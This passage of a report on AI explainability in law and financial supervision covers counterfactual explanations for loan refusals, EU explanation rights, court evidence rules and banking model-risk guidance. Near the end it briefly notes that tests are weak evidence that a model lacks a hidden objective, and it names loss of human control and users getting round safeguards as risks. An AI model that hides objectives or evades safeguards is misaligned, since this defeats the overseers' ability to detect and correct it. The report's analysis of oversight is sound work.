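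Langenbucher and Bauer, in *Explaining Credit Scores*, doubt that the ruling helps consumers. Mathematical methods can simplify a complicated model enough for a specialist, or even a consumer, to follow, but only if somebody outside the company has access to the model. If consumers cannot get the formula, they cannot give it to experts who could audit it or help them in court. The company could also pick flattering counterfactuals, because nobody else could generate any. Langenbucher and Bauer want a neutral intermediary, probably a public body, to examine the model directly and produce standard explanations for anyone who asks.

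The Court held that a formula is not an adequate explanation, but a company may still have to disclose one if the authority or court orders it in a particular case. The criticism that the judgment denies people the formula is therefore overstated. It is right about what most applicants will get, though, because a company has no general duty to hand over its formula with the explanation.

German courts have since had to decide whether, and in how much detail, the credit bureau SCHUFA must explain to people how it calculates their scores. Janal (2026), in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, describes four such cases. According to Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, the court rejected that defence in October and held that SCHUFA must explain how it weighs each type of data. It sent all four cases back to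 the appeal court in Dresden. An explanation of the weights would give an applicant's expert more usable information than a single counterfactual.

### A counterfactual for one applicant

Suppose a lender in Vienna uses the following formula and refuses anyone with 10 points or more:

risk points = 12 − (yearly income ÷ €5,000) + 1.5 × (missed payments on file) + 3 if the applicant lives in a listed district

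Ines earns €30,000, has two missed payments on file and lives in a listed district. She gets 12 − 6 + 3 + 3 = 12 points, so the lender refuses her. The lender's software looks for a counterfactual by changing her data and recalculating her score.

| Change to the application | Points | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | Refusal |
| Income of €41,000 | 9.8 | Offer |
| One missed payment instead of two | 10.5 | Refusal |
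| No missed payments | 9 | Offer |
| A district that is not listed | 9 | Offer |

Three of these changes would each have led to an offer, and such software usually reports the smallest. It ignores the district because applicants cannot easily change it. Income and missed payments are measured in different units, so the lender has to choose a way to compare them. Suppose it divides each change by the typical difference between applicants, which it puts at €20,000 of income or one missed payment. The change in income then has a size of 0.55 and the change in missed payments a size of 2.

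The lender therefore sends Ines a letter with the sentence, "We would have offered you the loan if you had earned €41,000." If the lender had set the typical difference in income at €5,000, the change in income would have had a size of 2.2, and the letter would have mentioned the missed payments instead.

The sentence is true and easy to understand, and Ines can use it to plan. It helps her much less if she thinks the refusal was wrong. Suppose both missed payments belong to another woman with the same name. Ines should then have had 9 points and received an offer, but a letter about income gives her no reason to check her payment record. She also cannot object to the district rule, because she does not know it exists.

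*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) explains why this is likely to happen. Counterfactuals have mostly served recourse, which means telling people what to change to get a better result next time. A useful counterfactual for recourse names something the person can change, such as income. Someone contesting a past decision often needs one that names something the decision-maker should not have considered, such as race or sex, which people usually cannot change, so one counterfactual will rarely serve both purposes.

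Huang and Grote argue that people should be able to rely on any true counterfactual that involves a forbidden factor, even if a smaller change would also have altered the decision. If an employer would have hired Kenji had he been white, it does not matter that one more year of experience would also have got him the job.

Finding such counterfactuals can take a lot of work. A model might reject a black woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man with the same record. To rule out discrimination, someone has to test changing several factors together as well as one at a time. Three forbidden yes-or-no factors give 7 possible changes to test, and ten give 1,023.

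The right counterfactual may not be enough either. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder and failed to get low-skilled service jobs after taking personality tests. It would help him to learn that a better test result would have brought an interview, but he would still have to show that his illness had lowered the result and that it did not affect his work. He had reports from earlier jobs as evidence about his work, but another applicant given the same counterfactual might have none.

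They propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a case worker who knows the law, the subject and the system. Ines could then ask what would have happened in another district. For wrong data, they recommend the simpler remedy of showing people the record and asking whether it is correct. In *Dun & Bradstreet*, the Court treated access to one's own data as a separate right, so Ines should request her data whatever her letter says.

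The limit on questions protects the company's secrets and other people's privacy. The Vienna lender's formula has only four unknown numbers (the starting value and three weights). If the lender answered each question with a score, Ines could work out the whole formula from her own score and three more. Yes-or-no answers would give away much less but still reveal the effect of the district.

### Three rights to an explanation

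Ines may have rights under three European laws, which differ in when they apply and what they cover.

| Law | When the right applies | What the person can ask for | In application from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A significant decision based solely on automated processing | Meaningful information about the logic, significance and expected consequences | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A significant decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system, if the person thinks it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights | The role of the AI system in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 under the original timetable |
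| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | The logic and risks of the processing, and its significance and effects on the decision | 20 November 2026 |

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's main rules on high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. These include the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, but not Article 86 itself. Lawyers could then dispute whether anyone can use Article 86 before the postponed rules apply.

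The answer may not matter much for a loan. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) points out that Article 86 applies only to the extent that no other EU law provides the same right, and concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive governs credit scoring instead. He is probably right about the explanation of the score, but the words "to the extent" leave room to argue that an applicant can still use Article 86 to ask about something the directive does not clearly cover, such as what part the system played alongside the human staff.

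The directive is also easier for an applicant to use, because it requires only that the assessment involved automated processing. The GDPR right covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a lender might try to escape it by having an employee approve every refusal. The Court of Justice made this harder in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, which treated a credit score as a decision in itself if the lender draws strongly on it. The directive also lets the applicant express a view and ask the lender to review the decision.

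Article 18(3) of the directive requires a credit assessment to rest on relevant and accurate information about a person's income, expenses and other "financial and economic circumstances". If Ines finds out that the lender used her district, she could argue that where she lives is not one of these circumstances.

Courts will probably use the older right to interpret the newer ones. Górski treats the GDPR as an important guide to the directive because their wording is so similar, and the Swiss banking-law site CDBF suggests in *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* that the CK ruling could help define the scope of Article 86.

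### Can these methods show that a refusal was wrong?

Huang and Grote set a fairly low standard, under which information is good enough for contesting a decision if it shows a serious possibility of error and so triggers a review. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what grounds should make a lender reverse its decision, and conclude that the usual explanation methods do not provide them.

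A lender wants to lend to people who will repay, but it cannot know in advance who will, so it estimates the probability of repayment and decides how much risk to accept. A decision is "normatively" correct if it matches what the person would have done. It is "epistemically" correct if it matches what the true probability calls for, given the facts the lender used and the risk it chose to accept. On this account, an applicant who wants to overturn a refusal has to show that it was incorrect in one of these ways.

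A counterfactual cannot do this, even when the applicant's complaint seems reasonable. Suppose a man has the same payment record as Ines and lives in the same district, but earns €40,000. He scores exactly 10 points and is refused. With an income of €41,000, he would have scored 9.8 and been offered a loan. He may feel that two people who differ only by €1,000 in income deserve the same decision. If he is right, the lender has made a mistake about one of them, but the mistake may have been to approve the person with the higher income.

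Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for two other methods. LIME's weighted sum, for example, might show that asking for a larger loan would raise an applicant's chances. This absurd-looking result proves only that the model's estimate is wrong for some application close to this one. Anchors, the other method, looks for a set of facts that nearly always fixes the result in similar cases. That set can conflict with a person's idea of a sufficient reason, but again the error may concern somebody else. Most models make errors somewhere, so such a conflict is weak evidence that this applicant's decision was wrong. Common sense can also be wrong. A very high income may go with irregular self-employment, which can make repayment less likely.

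This argument is sound, but it concerns mistakes about repayment, and the paper deliberately sets discrimination aside. If the law forbids the lender to use the district, Ines has to show that the district changed the result, whether or not she would have repaid. That is a fact about the model, and a counterfactual is a good way to establish it. The two papers therefore mostly address different questions, and a judge should find out which question the applicant is asking before deciding whether a counterfactual is useful.

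Freiesleben and colleagues recommend three kinds of evidence for the question about repayment. The most straightforward is evidence that the data are incorrect. If Ines proves that she missed no payments, and the lender's formula then gives her 9 points, the lender can defend its refusal only by doubting its own formula.

Ines can also bring facts that the formula leaves out, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. A teacher who suspects a student of cheating will look at earlier drafts if the student brings them, but a fixed formula has no input for such evidence. Nobody has a formula for judging it either, so Ines has to persuade a person at the bank, which is why the right to express a view matters.

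The remaining kind, predictive multiplicity, arises because training usually involves some arbitrary choices, including random ones. Different choices could have given the lender many other models that perform equally well. Suppose it trains 100 such models and 30 of them accept Ines. Then 70 are wrong if she should be accepted and 30 are wrong if she should be refused, so a model chosen at random from the group has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong about her.

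Freiesleben and colleagues think this can make a refusal indefensible. That seems too strong for a 70–30 split. The figure is about how the lender picked its model, and most of the equally good models still refuse Ines. The split is an excellent reason for a person to look at her case, and for a lender to tell applicants when its models disagree, but a judge could not use it to determine which decision should replace the refusal.

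Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all of this, including a chance to try other inputs. The CK ruling does not go that far. They accept that their proposals could be costly and expose company secrets.

### Explanation and justification

Górski thinks the law should instead ask for the reasons that support a decision. Philosophers call this the context of justification and distinguish it from how someone came to a conclusion, the context of discovery. People expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, not a description of which neurons fired during the trial. Górski says that technical explanations of AI are often like the description of neurons, and that a right to them is a "regulatory fiction" because it does not help consumers.

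Some of his evidence comes from his own work with lawyers. When researchers showed them passages in which an explanation method had marked the influential words, the lawyers were unsure how to interpret them. He also criticizes courts in Amsterdam and Austria for accepting a model's overall weights as a sufficient explanation. A model may give income half the weight across all cases even though credit history decided a particular case.

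On his view, a bank that uses a credit score is like a judge who consults an expert. The judge may accept the expert's opinion but cannot give "the expert decided" as the reason for the judgment. Likewise, the bank should tell Ines which facts and rules justify refusing her, in a form that she can answer. *An uninterpretable right* similarly argues that counterfactuals do not show why a decision based on a statistical inference is legitimate. For example, "You would have got the loan with €41,000" does not explain why a lender may reasonably require €41,000.

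This argument strongly supports adding a justification, but gives little reason to accept one alone. A lender can write a respectable justification for a refusal that depended on the district, just as a language model can describe carrying the 1 when it added in some other way. Ines could then argue about income for months without addressing the reason she was refused. The ruling on CK also requires an account of what the company "actually applied", which a justification written afterwards may not provide. Górski's conclusion is more moderate than his title, since he wants the right to cover technical explanations as well as legal justification.

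A judge therefore needs both the justification, to see whether the stated ground is lawful, and tests on the model, to see whether that ground was the real one. Górski suggests that language models could write the justifications but acknowledges that they may invent facts. A lender that used them this way would have to run the same tests on the generated justifications.

Researchers and lawyers have done little to help judges with those tests. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber concluded in a 2026 review that most of the literature meant to connect law with explanation methods fails to do so. Part of the difficulty may be that there is no single legal standard to meet. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024), Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues worked out what several fields of European law require, including company directors' duties, data protection and product liability. They found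 that each field needs explanations with different properties. Existing methods did not fully meet any field's requirements, and were especially weak at showing that an explanation is correct and how confident anyone should be in it.

### Expert evidence in American courts

People in the United States have no general right to an explanation of an automated decision, although lenders must give their reasons for refusing credit. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that the federal consumer finance agency issued guidance in 2022 and 2023 saying lenders could not avoid this duty by claiming their models were too complex to explain. The agency withdrew that guidance in May 2025, but the duty remains. From 1 January 2027, a Colorado law will require explanations of important automated decisions.

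If a loan refusal is challenged in federal court, the judge must decide whether to admit expert evidence about how the model works. The test comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether an anti-nausea drug had caused birth defects. The Supreme Court held that a judge must check that an expert's method is reliable and relevant before a jury hears the results. The table applies the questions the Court suggested for this check to an expert who has analysed a lender's model and concluded that postcode played no part in a refusal.

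| Question from *Daubert* | What a judge could ask this expert |
|---|---|
| Can people test the method, and have they? | Has anyone tried it on a model that was known to use postcode? |
| Have other specialists reviewed it? | Who has published criticism of the method, and what did they find? |
| What is its error rate? | How often does it miss an effect of postcode? |
| Do standards control its use? | Did you fix the steps and the measure before you saw the results? |
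| Do specialists generally accept it? | Do they accept it for explaining single decisions, or only for finding bugs? |

These questions suit a reader who will never follow the mathematics, because they mostly concern the method's record, but they are still hard to use. Chief Justice Rehnquist, who dissented in part, said he did not know what his colleagues meant by "falsifiability" and feared that judges would have to become amateur scientists. An expert may also confidently offer the wrong number, such as how often a surrogate agrees with the model overall, which does not measure how often its explanations of individual refusals are wrong.

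The judge applies these questions under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Since December 2023, the rule has explicitly required the side offering an expert to show that the expert's method and its application are more likely than not reliable. If the lender's expert has no error rate for explanations of single decisions, the judge has good reason to limit the testimony to narrow findings that the other side can check, such as the effect of changing the postcode in this application.

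Rule 702 applies to witnesses, which may leave a loophole. A lender could have an office manager testify that the software printed a certain report, without calling anyone who can say whether the report is right. The judiciary's rules committee therefore published a proposed Rule 707 for comment in August 2025. Under the proposal, machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have to satisfy Rule 702 if the same evidence would have to satisfy it when given by a witness. The proposal exempts the output of simple scientific instruments.

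The comment period on Rule 707 closed in February 2026, but the rule is not yet in force. It still needs the Supreme Court's approval, and Congress must have time to object, so on the normal timetable it could not take effect before December 2027. The rule would only partly close the loophole, because the judge would have to assess the machine's reliability without an expert witness to question.

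### Scores that nobody could check

Judges have not always insisted on access to a model's workings. Górski cites the Wisconsin case of Eric Loomis, in which the courts accepted a secret formula for predicting reoffending, as long as the judge had separate reasons for the sentence. That condition is reasonable if the reasons really are separate, but this is hard to establish once a judge has seen the score. The problem may grow as courts adopt AI for their own work. Metikoš, Iglesias Keller and colleagues (2026) warn in *Comparing the right to an explanation of judicial AI by function* that opaque systems can prevent the parties to a case from contesting vital evidence.

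A federal court in Houston was stricter in 2017. The city's school district paid the software company SAS to estimate how much each teacher had contributed to pupils' test results, and used low scores as grounds for dismissal. SAS kept its formulas and code secret, so teachers could not recalculate their scores, and the district did not verify them. The district had told teachers that it could not correct one score without rerunning the analysis for everyone, which might change other teachers' scores.

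The teachers' union sued. Under the US Constitution, a public employer must give people with a protected right to their jobs a fair procedure before it dismisses them. Judge Stephen Smith ruled that the case could go to trial on this point because teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. He did not need to understand the formula to reach this conclusion. He rejected the union's other main argument, that the scores were too unreliable for the district to use at all, because the Constitution requires only that a public body's methods be rational.

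The judge also accepted that SAS could keep its formula secret. He reasoned that if a public body makes such serious decisions with a secret formula that nobody can check, the remedy is to end the policy while leaving the formula secret. The case settled later that year without a trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of these scores as long as the scores could not be verified.

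Ines could not use the same argument against a private lender in the United States, because this part of the Constitution binds only public bodies. Freiesleben and colleagues make a similar argument about Europe, however, suggesting that an organization should perhaps not automate its decisions if it cannot give people the means to contest them.

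## Giving a regulator grounds to permit or restrict a system

A regulator decides whether lenders may use a class of systems, on what conditions, and whether a particular firm is fit to run them. It can act for many people at once and earlier than a court, which can usually stop an employer or a lender from using a secret formula only after somebody has lost a job or a loan and sued. The regulator therefore needs to know where a system is likely to fail and whether anyone would notice. An explanation of why one applicant was refused helps little with either question.

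Banking and insurance supervisors have written the most about this, because the firms they supervise relied on mathematical models long before neural networks became common. In 2001 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, warned that a black box "not well understood by bank personnel" gave no confidence in a bank's estimates of who would default. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), written for the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, examines how well the rules issued since then work for AI.

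### Official definitions and the readers they assume

Supervisors have no agreed definition of explainability. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues collected several, and they differ mainly in who is supposed to understand.

| Source | What explainability means | Assumed reader |
|---|---|---|
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator, 2021 | How far bank personnel reasonably understand the AI's decision processes and results | Bank staff |
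| US regulators jointly, 2021 | How the AI uses inputs to produce outputs | None stated |
| Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), UK, 2023 | How far people can understand the model's workings in non-technical terms | Someone without technical training |
| OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries | Giving people affected by a result easy-to-understand information about how the system reached it | The person affected |

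Under the OCC's definition, a lender's model is explainable if the lender's own specialists understand it, even if no applicant could. Under the OECD's definition, a good letter to the applicant might be enough, even if nobody at the bank could say how the model will treat next year's customers. The joint American definition is the loosest. A file of weights would meet it, because the file shows exactly how a network turns inputs into outputs. The PRA's definition excludes the file but might accept a non-technical sentence that conveys almost no information, such as "The model considers your finances as a whole".

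The terms are also used inconsistently. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "explainability" for why a model gave a result and "interpretability" for how it got there. The American standards agency NIST uses the two words the other way round. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also point out that explainability is a matter of degree, so a supervisor will often have to conclude that a model is explainable "to a certain extent". A regulator would do better to name the reader and the decision in its rules than to ask for an explainable model and let the firm decide what that means.

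### Rules that presuppose understanding

Model-risk management is how a bank builds, checks, uses and retires its models so that faulty ones don't cause losses or bad decisions. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed guidelines for it from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US. Only a couple mentioned explainability, but most model-risk management practices depend on it. Under many of the guidelines, directors and senior managers should understand models well enough to challenge them. Developers have to document a model's theory, assumptions, logic and limitations, and independent reviewers have to judge whether it is conceptually sound. Under American guidance from 2011, staff who used a model were supposed to be able to question its assumptions when the results made no sense.

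A neural network fits these rules badly. The lender's engineers can document the training data and the layout of the network, but if the network has learned to treat irregular income as missing income, their documentation won't include that assumption because nobody chose it. Some rules for banks' internal models also require results to be "plausible and intuitive". Dutch supervisors have noted that an AI model can produce an unintuitive result that turns out to be the better estimate. The requirement can therefore flag discoveries as well as mistakes, and a reviewer would need a faithful explanation to tell them apart.

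Language models add difficulties of their own. They choose each word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Some models also update themselves as new data arrive, and the guidelines don't make clear which updates require a fresh review.

Firms also have to rate their models by risk and check the riskier ones more often and more thoroughly. A model that nobody can explain gets a high rating when its use is important, so it must undergo more of the checks that presuppose an explanation. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call this "somewhat ironic". The high rating seems right, because an unexplained model in an important job deserves more attention. But the firm may be unable to complete the extra checks, and the guidelines seldom specify what should happen then.

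The guidelines disagree most about models bought from outside suppliers. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from outside suppliers. The 2011 American guidance let banks rely more on varying the inputs and comparing the model with others. Japan allows reviewers to work from the best information available. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates says that a firm must not treat a supplier's model as fit for purpose unless the firm fully understands it. The Emirati rule gives a regulator the strongest grounds for a restriction, but taken literally it would exclude nearly every commercial language model. The American and Japanese rules are easier to follow, but they lower the standard of checking for the models that banks understand least.

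### What can stand in for an explanation

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that the amount of explanation required should depend on how a system is used. A firm might need little explanation for a tool that summarizes internal documents and much more for one that refuses credit. The firm should also have to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one by testing both under a range of very different conditions. If one explanation method isn't informative enough, supervisors could require several, chosen for different readers.

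Their boldest proposal is a waiver that would let a supervisor permit a model that falls somewhat short of the standard, if it performs much better than simpler ones and the firm adds safeguards. They suggest frequent tests that the model gives stable results, some by outsiders, as well as continuous monitoring, better control of data and human oversight. "Circuit breakers" would halt the model automatically in extreme or unexpected conditions, and for the most important uses the bank would have to be ready to switch it off quickly.

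Some of these safeguards replace understanding more fully than others. A circuit breaker works even if nobody knows why the model went wrong, as long as someone has chosen a sensible trigger. Human oversight depends more on understanding, because an employee who doesn't know where the lender's model tends to fail will probably approve its mistakes. A firm that offers oversight in place of an explanation therefore still has to show what its overseers know.

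Limits on use are more dependable. Banks have to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that shareholders bear losses before depositors do. Regulators let some banks estimate the risk of their loans with their own models, and a lower estimate means they need less capital. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest allowing complex models only for certain kinds of loan, or with a stricter output floor. The floor keeps a bank's capital requirement from falling below a set percentage of what the regulator's standard method would require.

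Suppose a bank's loans amount to £800 million of risk under the standard method but £400 million under the bank's own model. If the bank needs capital worth 8 per cent of the risk, using the model alone would cut its requirement from £64 million to £32 million. Once fully in force, Basel III, the current international standard, sets a floor at 72.5 per cent of the standard method's figure, which would raise the risk to £580 million and the capital to £46.4 million. A stricter floor of 90 per cent would raise the capital to £57.6 million.

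The capital floor limits the damage that an unexplained error can do to the bank, even if nobody finds the error. It does not protect people the model wrongly refuses a loan, because a bank does not have to hold capital against a loan it never made.

The last proposal is to train supervisors' staff to assess the explanations firms submit. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say this is "no trivial task", because even the simpler models can be hard to follow.

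### Should better performance buy an exemption?

The case for the waiver is that prohibition also does harm. A bank with a worse model lends more money to people who can't repay and turns away more who can. If a complex model detects problems earlier, a safety rule that bans it makes the bank less safe.

One objection is that the gain may not exist. Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute observed in 2023 that complex models do not always predict better than simple ones. The short bail checklist that matched random forests is a good example. Comparing the models first, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose, answers this objection fairly well.

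A firm measures performance on past cases, but a supervisor wants an explanation partly to learn where future cases may turn out differently. An average can also hide who is worse off under a new model. Suppose the model cuts defaults on 10,000 loans from 500 to 400, partly by refusing 300 self-employed people who would have repaid. The lender can count the 100 defaults it avoided, but its records won't show that the people it refused would have repaid.

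The waiver is also meant only for models whose explainability gap is "limited", and it is hard to see how anyone would measure that gap. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues themselves list, among the limits of current methods, the lack of accepted measures of how correct or complete an explanation is.

Accepting accuracy in place of an explanation is easiest to defend where mistakes show up quickly and staff can undo them, as with fraud alerts that an employee checks the same day. The case for it is weak when a lender refuses credit. A lender that owes its customers reasons must also still give them, however accurate its model is.

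### Insurers, Canada and Project Noor

In its July 2025 advice on AI, summarized by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors recommends fitting the depth of an explanation to its reader, with more technical detail for auditors and supervisors than for policyholders. Insurers should be able to explain results meaningfully, especially when those results affect customers or the insurer's solvency. An insurer could keep to simple models, or use a complex model only to challenge and adjust a traditional one. If it deploys a complex model, it could use SHAP or LIME to help explain the results, while recognizing the limits of these methods. Where the system can't be trusted in unfamiliar conditions, it should fail safely or pass the case to a person.

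This is sensible advice, but its example for consumers is less convincing. In it, a driver is told that driving history had a 40 per cent impact on the premium, vehicle type 30 per cent and location 20 per cent. The driver can't tell whether location raised or lowered the premium, or what the premium would be for a different car. The explanation is shorter than an auditor's report, but it still gives the kind of information a developer would want.

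Canada's banking and insurance supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), has issued *Guideline E-23*, which takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers every federally regulated financial institution. It bans no type of model, according to OSFI's *Backgrounder*. Firms set their own explainability requirements, which may vary with a model's purpose, autonomy, applicable regulations and possible effect on customers. Reviewers independent of the developers then check whether the model is explainable enough for its intended use. Before the model goes live, the firm reviews the requirements again and sends explanatory outputs "to the appropriate stakeholders". OSFI added guidance on explainability at several of these stages because stakeholders had asked for more.

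Guideline E-23 comes close to setting out which decision an explanation is for before setting out who will read it. But it defines a model's stakeholders as those involved in its life cycle, use and governance, such as developers, reviewers, users and lawyers. A refused applicant is not obviously among them, so a Canadian bank could probably comply fully with E-23 by explaining its model well to its own staff. The customer would have to rely on other laws for an explanation.

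Supervisors could also use their own tools to examine models. In August 2025, the BIS Innovation Hub started Project Noor with the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Innovation Hub launches Project Noor to explain AI models* (2025), the partners are building prototypes that turn a model's logic into readable text and pictures, so that supervisors can assess its fairness, robustness and consistency. The project sets no standards, and firms remain responsible for explaining their models.

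Noor's tools could make it harder for a firm to choose the most flattering chart, provided the supervisor can run them on the firm's actual model. But the methods these tools are likely to draw on have the same faults whether a supervisor or a bank uses them, and a clear picture may make those faults harder to spot.

### The American turn towards consequences

American supervisors have since moved away from general demands for understanding. On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the handbook that contained its definition of explainability, so the reference to "bank personnel" no longer has official force.

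The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which all three agencies issued, still states that effective use "depends on a clear understanding of a model's limitations". It mentions interpretability measures only as one option, along with comparison to other models, for reviewers when a model's theory is hard to assess. According to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, the guidance no longer includes explicit expectations about the board's role. It applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring the guidance, but they can still act against unlawful or unsafe practices.

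The new text is fairly good on who would notice a failure. It calls for "effective challenge" by people with enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to report them and enough standing in the bank to get something changed. It also calls for banks to compare a model's outputs with what later happened, though that comparison will miss the 300 self-employed people.

The guidance covers the lender's network but leaves out generative and agentic AI, which write text or take actions by themselves. Other documents have begun to cover these systems. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the umbrella group for state regulators, whose members supervise about 79 per cent of American banks, has published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers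 and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve and two other federal regulators have been asking banks whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems.

In November 2026 the OCC (2026) issued a framework for its examiners on what it now calls "Super Intelligence", a term that includes ordinary AI. The framework suggests classifying systems by what could go wrong, how much authority the bank has given them and how closely people supervise them, with less weight on how sophisticated they are. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that explainability remains one of many factors in the risk assessment and that the framework creates no new expectations for banks.

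Restricting what a system is authorized to do seems the right place to start with agents, because a payment limit holds even if nobody can explain why an agent tried to exceed it. This works less well for a system whose only function is to make decisions. A lender can't restrict what its credit model is authorized to do without defeating the model's purpose, so the supervisor still has to ask how the model treats different people.

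### Two technical standards that name their readers

Engineers who work on robots and aircraft have been more specific than most financial supervisors about who explanations are for. In 2022 the international engineering association IEEE published standard 7001 on the transparency of autonomous systems. It distinguishes five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, bodies that certify safety, accident investigators, and lawyers or other expert advisers in legal proceedings. For each group it describes levels of transparency from 0 (none) to 5. For users, level 1 calls for accessible written information about how the system behaves. At level 3 a user can ask the system why it has just done something, and at level 4 what it would do in a given situation. The levels for accident investigators mostly concern what the system records.

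The standard lets a regulator or buyer set the level a product must reach, say level 3 for users and level 4 for investigators, and then check whether the product complies. E-23 leaves banks to devise a similar scale themselves.

In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency classifies explanations partly by when they are used. Explanations used during development or after a flight are for the engineers who build a system, the authorities who certify it and the investigators who examine accidents. Those used during operation are for pilots and air traffic controllers. An investigator may spend months on recorded data, but a pilot may have only a few seconds to decide whether to follow the system's advice to change course. The agency therefore asks that information for the crew be relevant, well timed and suitably detailed.

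The two approaches differ slightly here. A scale from 0 to 5 encourages people to treat a higher number as better, but a pilot in a busy cockpit may be safer with less explanation. Similarly, a loan officer talking to a customer can make better use of one reliable warning ("this model is often wrong about the self-employed") than of a full attribution chart. The regulator can ask for the chart later if the bank has kept it.

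### What deployers and overseers must understand under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act also distinguishes between readers. Article 13 concerns the deployer, the organization that uses a high-risk system, such as a bank that buys a credit-scoring model. The supplier must make the system transparent enough for the bank to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may create risks. Where appropriate, they must also state how well it performs for particular groups, which would include a warning about self-employed applicants.

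Suppliers must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". A supplier might argue that its system has no such ability, so there is nothing to describe. The stronger argument is that the supplier still has a general duty to let deployers interpret the output, though it is unclear how much interpretation this duty requires.

Article 14 is about the people who oversee the system. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable them to:

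- understand its relevant capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on a machine too readily;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse a result;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

Most of these are things a person can do, which makes them easier to check than "sufficient understanding". For example, the senior employee who approved a refusal four seconds after it reached her screen could hardly have interpreted it. None requires an overseer to know how the network computes a score. A separate article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

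These duties are not yet in force for high-risk systems. The postponement that the European Commission proposed in 2025 became law on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review reports that stand-alone high-risk systems, including those that assess credit, now have until 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Banks that want to test what their overseers understand therefore have about a year to do so. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, confirms that the date is 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery and medical devices.

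### What developers of general models have to show

A bank that builds its credit tool on a general-purpose language model depends on documents from the model's developer. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers to give such customers enough information to understand a new model's capabilities and limitations. A voluntary EU code of practice includes a standard form for this, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think it somewhat eases the problem of banks using models they know little about. The form covers matters such as the model's design and training data, but it won't show a bank why the model treated one applicant differently from another.

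Developers of the most capable models have further duties. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its developer must evaluate it, try to provoke dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Developers who follow the code's safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model. They must consider at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of human control.

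The report argues that the remaining risk is acceptable and includes evidence from evaluations, with random samples of inputs and outputs so that officials don't see only the developer's favourite examples. It does not have to explain how the model produces its answers. Requiring that would have led either to a ban or to many unreliable explanations, because so little of a large network can be explained. As a result, the argument relies mostly on tests, which are weak evidence that a model lacks a hidden objective, especially when outside evaluators have limited access.

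The code also requires developers to state the foreseeable conditions under which their argument would no longer hold. A developer might write that its case fails if the model can do certain tasks without visible reasoning, or if users find a reliable way round its safeguards. Officials can watch for these events without being able to read a circuit diagram, and can reopen the decision when one occurs.

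## Testing whether the intended reader has understood

Once the postponed parts of the AI Act apply, banks will need overseers who understand what a credit-scoring system can't do. The easiest way to check is to ask them, but people are poor judges of their own understanding. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed this even for familiar objects such as zips and can openers.

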